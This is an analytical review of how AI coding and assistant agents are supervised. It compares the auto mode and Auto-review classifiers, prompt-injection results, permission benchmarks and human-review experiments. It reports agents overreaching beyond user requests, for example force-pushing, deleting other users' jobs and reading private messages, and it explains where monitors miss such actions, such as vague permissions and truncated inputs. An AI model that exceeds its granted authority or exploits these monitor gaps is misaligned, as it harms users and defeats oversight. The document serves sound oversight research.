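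Unlike auto mode's classifier, this reviewer receives the output of the agent's tools and can make its own read-only checks. For example, it could find out who owns a branch before approving its deletion. But hostile text in a web page or file can reach the reviewer too.

Auto-review interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can override one refusal for a single retry. The retry goes through review again, and the reviewer can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

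### The makers' test results

Anthropic published its main scores for auto mode in March 2026. OpenAI's scores come from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026).

| Product and test cases | Number of cases | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto mode, employees' ordinary actions | 10,000 | 0.4% | |
| Auto mode, real overreach | 52 | | 17% |
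| Auto mode, synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | | 5.7% |
| Auto-review, employees' requests to leave the sandbox | Not given | 0.9% | |
| Auto-review, synthetic overreach | Not given | | 9.7% |

The 17% figure corresponds to about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 8% to 30%. The interval applies to overreach in general only if these cases are typical, which is doubtful. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing.

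Auto-review's lower miss rate, equivalent to 90.3% recall, doesn't show that it is the better reviewer, because OpenAI wrote the test cases for Auto-review, while Anthropic collected real ones. The two false-alarm rates also measure different things. OpenAI counted how often Auto-review refused requests that users had approved. If users approved some harmful requests without reading them, the 0.9% false-alarm rate includes correct refusals.

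Neither miss rate accounts for severity, so missing the deletion of a scratch file counts the same as missing the deletion of a customer database. Auto-review's recall was 99.3% on attacks that try to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data, but it fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that delete or tamper with data. They explain that the reviewer allowed most of the extra cases because the damage was not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed.

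Anthropic published newer results for auto mode in August 2026. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier. The classifier's miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Auto mode also blocked 89% of 1,053 dangerous commands in an experiment where human testers stopped far fewer.

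Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products on prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in a web page or file to redirect the agent. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Most of that difference comes from the underlying models. With no reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

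### Why the base rate matters

A benchmark's makers choose its mix of harmful and harmless cases, so a company also needs to know the base rate, or how often its own agent attempts something harmful. The table applies auto mode's March scores to 10,000 actions at three possible base rates.

| Overreach attempts | Missed | Correctly blocked | False alarms | False alarms as a share of all blocks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
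| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 40 | 98% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 40 | 83% |
| 100 | 17 | 83 | 40 | 32% |

The same classifier could let through one harmful action in every 60,000 actions or one in every 600, depending on how common harmful actions are. When they are rarer, users who look into a block will nearly always find that it was a mistake, so they may learn to ignore blocks.

The base rate of overreach also affects whether the slower check is worthwhile. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of overreach and gave false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary actions. If 10 in 10,000 actions are overreach, adding the slower check prevents about 810 false alarms but misses one more case of overreach. This is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. If 100 in 10,000 actions are overreach, that limit falls to about 77 times.

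Anthropic points out that a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once. If a retry costs ten cents, the slower check saves money only when the average miss costs less than $78 at the lower rate, or $7.70 at the higher one. An agent with access to a production database could easily do more damage than that. But some false alarms stop the work altogether or interrupt a person, and those cost far more than ten cents.

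### When the danger is clear but the permission is not

Anthropic examined the overreaching actions that auto mode had missed. In most cases the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes. The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of the code, and the classifier took the request as permission. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

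Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate* with 128 deliberately vague requests. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs have similar names. The right answer depends only on the ticket number, the owner and the part of the system the user mentioned.

The agent attempted 142 actions that affected something outside the user's request, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%). Auto mode also blocked 22 of 111 legitimate actions (20%). Of the 115 actions it wrongly allowed, 51 were edits to files inside the project, which never reached the classifier. The agent often made these edits because it couldn't find the usual command. Among the actions that did reach the classifier, it allowed 70% of those that affected something outside the request and blocked 32% of the legitimate ones.

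Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They tested the April 2026 version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since changed. That version was most likely to miss commands aimed at a single target, which look routine, and it couldn't check who owned the target because it didn't receive the tools' output. Higher stakes seemed to make it block more actions, whether or not they were permitted. When requests concerned production systems instead of test systems, its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%.

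Models do much better when the evidence of permission is explicit. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 scenarios in which the proposed action stays the same but the evidence changes. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee has authority to approve it, and forbidden after someone revokes that authority. The researchers tested eight combinations of models and instructions on 160 cases, and two made no mistakes. One of those two used the open model Qwen3.5-27B, which was also right on 99.1% of 1,215 requests judged against formal access rules.

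A company could therefore record who may approve which refunds, up to what amount and until when, and give that record to the reviewer. The reviewer then wouldn't have to infer permission from a remark in a conversation.

Jing and colleagues also found that a reviewer can look safe because it is broken. In one run, a small model let through none of the 80 forbidden actions, but only 10 of the 80 permitted ones. It had stopped 58 of the forbidden actions only because the software couldn't read the format of its answers. After the researchers fixed the format, the model still let through no forbidden actions, but it let through 71 permitted ones. A test that counted only prevented harm would have given both versions the same score.

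Adding a second reviewer had a similar hidden drawback. On the requests with formal rules, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one action. Requiring a second model to agree eliminated that mistake but also 171 correct approvals.

### When the command hides its effect

Sometimes the reviewer can't tell from the action alone that it is dangerous. For example, a programmer may ask an agent to rebuild a project, and the agent proposes the standard command for deleting temporary files and starting again. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it could remove only temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another.

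*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox and reports what the command changed, which secrets it read and which network connections it attempted. A model then decides whether those effects fit the user's request. If it decides they don't, the software undoes them.

Caper let harm occur in 7.8% of 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, while the six existing systems tested each did so in at least 35%. Each dangerous task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1% of these. Reviewers that relied on the text tended to block both versions or neither. One of the six systems was Anthropic's auto mode, but the researchers ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its result doesn't show how Anthropic's product performs.

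Caper can undo changes only inside the sandbox. A refund agent can't pay a customer as an experiment and then take the money back, so this method suits file changes much better than payments or emails.

### Whose judgement the labels record

Ji and colleagues could work out the right answers mechanically, but most benchmarks depend on people or models to label the cases. Those labels may not match what a particular user wants.

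Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, asked three computer-science students what an agent should do in 156 situations: act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. All three agreed on 79 situations, two agreed on another 70, and all three differed on the remaining seven. Ten AI models matched the majority answer on 51% to 73% of the situations that had one. The best score isn't far below the 74% to 80% agreement between each student and the other two, so a perfect score would mean little.

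A high score doesn't show good judgement either. After seeing the cases, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for words associated with risk or missing information. It matched the students' decisions 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did. But when one important fact changed, such as whether the user could recover a deleted file, the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of cases (19%). The models' decisions changed in 46% to 71% of the pairs.

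Models and people also disagreed about how strictly to interpret a request. In one pair of cases, the proposed calendar change is the same, but the user asks the agent to move a meeting in one case and only to check the calendar for conflicts in the other. When the user hadn't asked for the action, the models were at least 78 percentage points less likely to take it. The students' support for acting fell by only 28 points, and a majority still favoured it in 8 of 12 such cases. Auto mode's rule that anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised would therefore block some actions these students supported.

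Labellers can agree on most cases and still leave a boundary unclear. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a person and an AI judge agreed on 97 of 100 cases about whether an agent had exceeded its authority. In one of the three cases where they disagreed, a user had asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows. The AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The person considered this overreach and the AI judge considered it useful context, a disagreement only the user could settle.

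Yan treats a user's preference for being asked first as separate from authorisation, and even a correct authorisation label doesn't capture that preference. A benchmark with one right answer per case can't represent two users with different preferences.

### How examples change a rule

A company can make its boundaries clearer by writing better rules. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested this with decision models, which return a probability for each question instead of text. The questions were rules such as "permanently deletes data". Ordinary software then applied a 50% threshold and could allow the action, block it or ask the user.

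Beno gave 23 models the rules in two forms: one-sentence definitions, and definitions with examples and counterexamples. The test cases included harmless actions designed to look dangerous, such as moving a file to the trash or quoting a delete command in a note. With the longer rules, the share of harmful properties the models detected rose by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and 21 of the 23 models raised fewer false alarms.

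One model, Jev 1.14, improved from 89.3% to 98.2%. It interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions (31%) with the short definitions and 12 (5%) with the longer rules. The 31% rate was high partly because the model checked 23 rules at once. Its false-alarm rate on the short definitions was only 2.5% per rule, but if errors were independent, 44% of harmless actions would trigger at least one rule. Companies that add a rule after every incident may therefore create more interruptions than they expect.

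The examples seem to have worked by showing where each rule stops applying, not by giving the models keywords to look for. When Beno replaced the names of commands and tools with general descriptions, the ten strongest models lost at most half a point. Three strong models did about as well when Beno rewrote the examples as ordinary paragraphs.

On 320 cases from new scenarios, the longer rules improved detection for 22 of the 23 models. But AI models wrote the cases, the labels and the examples, and the labels followed a rulebook whose details were missing from the short definitions. A model that "missed" a case under a short definition may have interpreted that definition reasonably but more narrowly. The improvement therefore partly measures how much the short definitions left out. Beno's company makes a product that uses such rules.

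The same study found that reviewers need to see the whole action. When Beno cut long actions to their first 16 kilobytes, harm detection fell by 9 to 39 points for 19 of 21 models. The size of the drop is uncertain because only 20 actions were that long, but no model can detect harm that appears only after the cut.

### Recognising a risk and acting on it

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can judge the risk of their own actions, using 328 situations and three tests. They described the risky action in general terms and asked the model whether it was dangerous. They showed the model a full record of an agent taking the action and asked the same question. They also put the model in the agent's place, just before the risky step, and let it continue.

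The models recognised over 98% of the risks in the general descriptions and between 60% and 88% in the full records. When they acted themselves, they behaved safely in only 5% to 26% of cases. All the situations came from runs in which an agent had already done something risky, so the rates don't describe ordinary work. The models, which ranged from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1, are also old now.

The same models did much better as separate reviewers. GPT-4o acted safely in 9% of cases when working alone, 54% when reminded about safety, and 72% when a second copy checked its proposed actions. This is good evidence for having a separate model review an agent's actions, even if the reviewer is no more capable than the agent.

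More recent models still show a gap between how they judge an action and how they act. Pochampally had ten of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, judge a proposed action and also carry out the same task with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when it was doing the work, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Some of the drop may be reasonable, because a model doing the work could choose a safer action than the one it had judged. Even so, a company can't use an agent's answers about examples to predict how often the agent will ask for approval.

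### Can a stated probability serve as a score?

The thresholds in the theory sections need calibrated probabilities, but auto mode gives only a yes or no, and Auto-review gives a grade. Because auto mode gives no probability of harm, there is no prediction to compare with the share of allowed actions that turn out to be harmful. Decision models do give numbers, and OpenAI describes those from its own decision service as calibrated.

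There is still little evidence for such claims. Beno didn't test calibration, but cites *TypedBench* (2026), which found that one decision model was underconfident and sensitive to wording. An underconfident model gives probabilities too close to 50%. It might score a refund with a 0.1% chance of harm at 1%, which would send the refund to review under the 0.2% threshold from the worked example. Beno also cites a study of security decisions in which models were accurate overall but missed whole categories of attack with high confidence. A company therefore needs to check calibration separately for each important kind of action.

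A model's probability can also change with the information it receives about costs. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) describes a test of four AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 in Codex, in which the policy they received affected their stated probability of failure. Jeffrey wanted scientists to avoid mixing evidence and values in this way. If a reviewer raises its estimate because misses are expensive, and the software lowers the threshold for the same reason, the company counts the cost twice. It can avoid this by leaving the costs out of the model's instructions and applying them only when it sets the threshold.

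### Learning from a user's past decisions

A system can try to infer a user's threshold from what they approve, instead of asking them to state it. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a programming agent that does this. Users can still set hard limits, such as never changing a certain folder, and ordinary software enforces them. For other actions, a statistical model estimates whether the user would want to be consulted. It uses 13 features, including the size of a change, how much of the program it affects and how often the user has approved or refused similar changes.

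Depending on the score, Hedwig goes ahead silently, goes ahead but lists the action in a summary, or stops to ask. It becomes more cautious about a file after the user refuses three changes to it, and less cautious after five approvals elsewhere. The language model that writes the code never receives these scores. Users can inspect and withdraw the preferences that Hedwig has inferred.

Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks involving 11 changes. They invented a cautious developer and a permissive one, gave Hedwig 20 past decisions from each, and gave Claude Code written rules stating the same preferences. Another AI model decided which changes required a question.

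| Simulated developer | Questions required | Hedwig asked | Claude Code asked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 required | 2, both required |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig caught everything the cautious developer would have wanted to see, while Claude Code did not follow two of its written instructions. But Hedwig also asked the permissive developer four unnecessary questions. The test covered only 11 changes and had no real users, so it shows that the method can work but not how well it would work in practice.

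The larger difficulty is that an approval may not show trust. In the test, the software inferred that any developer who approved at least 90% of past actions wanted fewer questions. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests, and suspected that many had stopped reading them closely. A system that learned from those users could mistake approval fatigue for trust and ask even fewer questions. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which might help it tell fatigue from trust, but the test couldn't show this because its simulated developers don't get tired.

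## Controlled experiments: how people set rules and review flagged actions

Experiments can test how carefully people read an agent's requests, because the researchers write the requests and can count how many bad ones people approve.

### Three ways to supervise the same day

In August 2026, Yan compared standing rules with two other arrangements. The 113 participants lived in the United States, worked outside the software industry and received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and travel planning. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for its tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the person's private messages.

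Some participants approved or denied each action. Others worked with automated review, in which a model allowed eight actions and escalated ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The rest first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. All the prompts used the same plain descriptions of the actions.

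| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time on prompts and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan estimates that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), though this second difference was narrowly non-significant under a stricter correction for testing several hypotheses. Participants in all three groups let most of the necessary actions through. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time, because people also had to set the rules.

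Yan assigned the first participants at random, then recruited extra people for the standing-rules group alone to even out the group sizes. The extra recruitment doesn't explain the result, because the differences were slightly larger in the original sample, at 25 and 19 points, though that sample had only 16 people with standing rules.

The comparison with automated review provides little evidence about products such as auto mode, where a model can refuse an action itself. Yan's model only escalated, so people still made the final decision on every case of overreach it flagged.

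### Preferences and commitments

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant attempted 245 overreach actions in total. The "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 through, and the "ask" rules sent the other 199 to participants as prompts. Participants approved 133 of those prompts, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that went through.

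People who set standing rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action and 46% under automated review. Part of this gap comes from selection, since people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts. But selection doesn't explain the overall result. Counting all the overreach, including what the rules settled automatically, 60% went through under standing rules and 40% under approval of each action. Perhaps people felt that setting rules had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment didn't test this.

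Yan describes the problem as a gap between a preference and a commitment. People who choose "ask me first" prefer to decide case by case, while "never" commits them to an answer in advance. Participants often held back from committing even when their preferences seemed clear. Before the simulated day, they judged two examples in each category. In 22 instances a person answered "never" to both examples or "do it automatically" to both, but the person set the matching rule in only 11 of them. Commitments might also have protected people from changing their minds later. Participants received 56 prompts for overreach that they had earlier said the assistant should never carry out on its own, and they approved 24.

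Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked no necessary work. But 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", and they approved 32 of the 46 requests to read their bank transactions or private messages. If everyone had chosen "never" for this category and kept their other decisions, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach, about the same as under automated review. Participants couldn't know when they set their rules that this category contained only overreach. The other three categories mixed necessary actions with overreach, and "never" rules there blocked 11 necessary actions.

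People may also have welcomed some of the overreach. Under standing rules, for example, all 31 people who saw a call to the airport to confirm a flight approved it. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may simply want it. The experiment therefore measures how well each arrangement kept the assistant to its assigned tasks, not how much damage it prevented. Even so, outcomes under standing rules were no closer to people's own earlier answers than outcomes under automated review. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much overreach they stopped.

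### What the fixed categories leave out

Yan assigned every action to its category by hand before the experiment. This kept software errors from affecting the comparison, but a real system would have to classify the actions itself. Five actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically under standing rules. All five were necessary and fairly harmless, such as looking up the travel time to the airport. But a real agent could also overreach in ways the categories don't cover, such as changing a security setting, and no rule would apply.

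Yan built a separate mapper that uses a language model to label software tools based on their names, descriptions and expected inputs. On 100 tools it had not seen before, its main label matched the human annotators' for 90% of tools, and its full set of labels matched theirs for 69%. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the mapper failed to block 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those that should have been allowed.

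Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the first figure to 11% and raised the second to 7%. It helped so little because the mapper's confidence was usually high even when it was wrong, and only 3 of 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. The test set deliberately included difficult tools, so error rates on ordinary ones may be lower, but Yan didn't test misleading descriptions, which an attacker could write. The mapper classifies what a tool can do and ignores the details of each call, so it would give a $5 payment and a $5,000 payment the same label.

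### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic studied a more extreme case: a single dangerous request among many ordinary ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

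The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. Of the 116 commands the classifier missed, the testers stopped six (about 5%). In this setting, having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

The setting probably lowered the human figure, because testers had no code of their own at risk and could reasonably assume that a practice environment was safe. A developer whose own database was at stake might read more carefully. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made the testers more careful than usual.

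Anthropic also doesn't list the commands or explain how it chose them, and commands that closely match the classifier's written rules would favour the classifier. A swapped command has no connection to the user's request, which makes it easier to recognise as unauthorised. The classifier did much worse on Ji and colleagues' vague requests, where the danger was choosing the wrong target. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment.

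Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. It released a short summary rather than a full paper. Still, the artificial setting alone probably doesn't explain so large a difference. Even if people stopped three times as many of these commands when working on their own code, they would stop about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

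### Whether long sessions cause more misses

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic describes this as people getting worse as sessions went on, which fits the idea of approval fatigue. Showing that the prompts caused the decline would require placing the dangerous command at a random point in each session, and Anthropic doesn't report doing so. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance because they approved everything quickly and so got further. The decline could also come from growing trust in an agent that had made 50 harmless requests, rather than from fatigue.

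Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because these testers missed about 83% of the commands near the start. Even then, they caught a smaller share than the exhausted reviewer in Turan's simulation.

In another experiment, accuracy stayed level over a similar number of decisions. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images each into smooth and non-smooth. The most accurate participants could win a bonus, and every image required a choice between two plausible answers. Approving an agent's next routine command requires much less thought, which may be why attention fades there. If so, making each prompt require a real decision would help more than limiting the number of prompts.

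### Errors in work that looks finished

People miss many errors even when checking is a large part of their task. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the basic tests but broke a stated requirement. The researchers had warned participants that the tests didn't cover everything. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%).

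When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though the longer time includes the work of fixing it. Python beginners resolved 17% of the defects, while advanced programmers resolved 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the share resolved, so a company's most frequent agent users may not be its best reviewers.

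Doctors had similar difficulty finding errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, summarised in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), they caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

### Following a wrong recommendation

Reviewers often see a model's recommendation along with the case, so researchers test for automation bias by deliberately making some recommendations wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six invented patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, and about 70% chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received only correct recommendations. The others received three recommendations with serious errors, and their diagnostic scores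 were 14 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

That figure probably overstates the harm from bad advice, because the comparison group had good advice instead of none. Physicians given the flawed recommendations were misled and also missed some useful help. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

Experience offers some protection against wrong AI output, but studies disagree about how much. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists a supposed AI rating for each of 50 mammograms. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI alarms cut the share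 of brain scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the most experienced readers' share stayed at 63%. Only nine people took part, so the study is weak evidence that experts are unaffected by false alarms.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign of automation bias when it tested whether doctors adopted a chatbot's assessments in their own clinical notes. Software could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying its output. But nobody planted errors in the assessments, so the result doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a bad one.

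### Showing reviewers a score

A risk score can mislead in the same way a written recommendation can. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report included an AI estimate of the percentage risk of cancer and a short interpretation. In half of the readings, the estimate was wrong by at least 33 percentage points.

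| Residents | Right decision with a correct score | Right decision with a wrong score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In cancer cases, a falsely low score cut the early-stage residents' share of correct decisions from 92% to 48%. A second opinion matters most in these cases because the model has missed the danger. Every report included a score, so the experiment can't show whether residents would do better overall without one.

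A score that describes the reliability of the advice may be more useful. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six invented patients with access to ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which were wrong. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average of three models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested these cues together, so it can't show which helped, and the confidence interval is wide enough that the benefit could be very small.

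The way an AI system's output is presented also affects people's accuracy. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers' accuracy generally fell when they saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the system. It rose again when they saw the system's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage.

More detail can also make reviewers more confident without making them better at reviewing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to check a web-browsing agent's answers. One interface showed the usual log of steps and screenshots. The other added a checklist of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unmet or unknown, and a list of the agent's assumptions.

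Accuracy was 72.9% with the usual log and 77.1% with the checklist, but the difference is too small to mean much. The published figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the log and 4.8 with the checklist. The green ticks may have contributed to this higher confidence, since the interface ticked every requirement that the agent assessed as met.

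Reviewers in these experiments never saw the threshold that had triggered the review, so it is unknown whether a refund reviewer would make better decisions after learning that a case had scored 12% against a limit of 10%.

### Rare targets and the mix of cases

People tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, and the students knew this, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Taking a majority vote of seven people raised the miss rate further, because a vote reinforces any mistake that most people make. A second reviewer may therefore add little if both reviewers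 have learned to expect harmless cases.

Pesenti and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their galaxy experiment, where people did worse on the common kind of galaxy and not on the rare one. People correctly identified 72% of smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Their accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when those were common.

People's expectations may explain the difference. The students knew that cancerous cells were rare, so they leaned towards "no". The galaxy participants received no feedback or information about the mix, and may have assumed it was roughly even. After a long run of one answer, they were more likely to switch to the other and be wrong. Both results suggest that a reviewer's beliefs about how common harm is can shift their threshold, even when the cases stay the same.

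Escalation changes how common harm is among the cases people see. In the invented refund table, 28 of all 1,000 refunds were harmful, compared with 22 of the 100 sent to review. Pesenti and colleagues found a similar concentration with real chest X-rays. When models passed on about 10% of the images, they passed on between 38% and 48% of the rare cases with a collapsed lung. A good risk score can therefore make rare targets easier to catch by removing harmless cases from the queue. But a company that changes its threshold should tell reviewers how common harmful cases now are in the queue, or they may keep judging by the old rate.

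### Fewer and clearer prompts

Yan's experiment was a small test of whether fewer prompts make people more careful. Participants under automated review saw the same seven overreach actions as those who had to review every action, but eight fewer harmless ones. They approved 46% of the overreach actions, compared with 40% in the other group, so fewer prompts brought no improvement. An 11-minute session may be too short for fatigue to matter, and participants knew that a model had already handled the actions it considered safe.

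Yan's experiment doesn't show how much plain descriptions of consequences help, because every group received them. Participants who decided on every action allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreach, so they clearly distinguished between the two. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. The wording may explain this difference, but so may frequency, since Yan's participants saw overreach in more than a third of their prompts and the testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. An experiment that varied only the description would show how much the wording matters.

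Yan also makes two suggestions that were not part of the experiment. One is to show people a few example actions before they choose a rule, along with an estimate of how many prompts choosing "ask" would produce. The other is to turn repeated approvals into a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient.

### Plans and checkpoints

Reviewing a plan takes less time than approving each step. Anthropic reports that in normal use, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of permission prompts. People evidently pay attention to plans, although they may reject one because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous.

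Experiments give less reason for optimism. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people could edit an agent's step-by-step plan for everyday tasks, such as a trip itinerary or a currency transaction, before the agent carried it out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite this study as evidence that involving people in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately, though the agent used GPT-3.5, an old model. In their own comparison of three ways to summarise an agent's work, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its process. They often defended wrong answers by saying the process seemed reasonable. Reviewing a plan can't replace checking irreversible steps, because a sensible plan to remove old branches can still end in a command that deletes the wrong ones.

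Checks partway through a task have more support. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a model that places checkpoints where they should save the most time, given the effort of each check and of redoing work after a mistake. In a test with 48 people, these checkpoints reduced the time to complete a task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. They saved time because people found errors before the agent built more work on them. The test measured time on tasks where people could fix mistakes, so this checkpoint schedule wouldn't suit an agent that sends payments.

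### Inserted test cases

Airport security services sometimes insert images of weapons into luggage scans to keep screeners alert. A company could similarly mix harmful test requests in with an agent's real ones, using software that would never carry them out. Anthropic's swapped command was a test of this kind. Such tests also measure the share of harmful requests that reviewers catch, a figure that the formulas for a review threshold require and few companies know.

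Epping and colleagues tested the method with 290 people on a commercial platform for labelling medical images. One in three images was a test case with a known answer, and people learned after each of these whether they had been right. Of the remaining images, 20% showed a cancerous cell. When the share was also 20% among the test cases, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the non-cancerous ones. Raising the share of cancerous test cases to 50% reduced the misses but increased the false alarms. The test cases seem to have shifted people's threshold for calling a cell cancerous more than they improved people's ability to recognise one.

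Some participants gave a probability instead of a yes or no. The researchers used the test cases to correct these probabilities, then averaged nine people's answers and corrected the average. When 20% of test cases were positive, this method had a miss rate of about 9% and a false alarm rate of about 3%, while simple votes from nine people had a miss rate of 28%. Correcting each person's answers but not the average raised the miss rate. Few companies could afford nine reviewers per case, but they could compare reviewers' stated probabilities with known outcomes.

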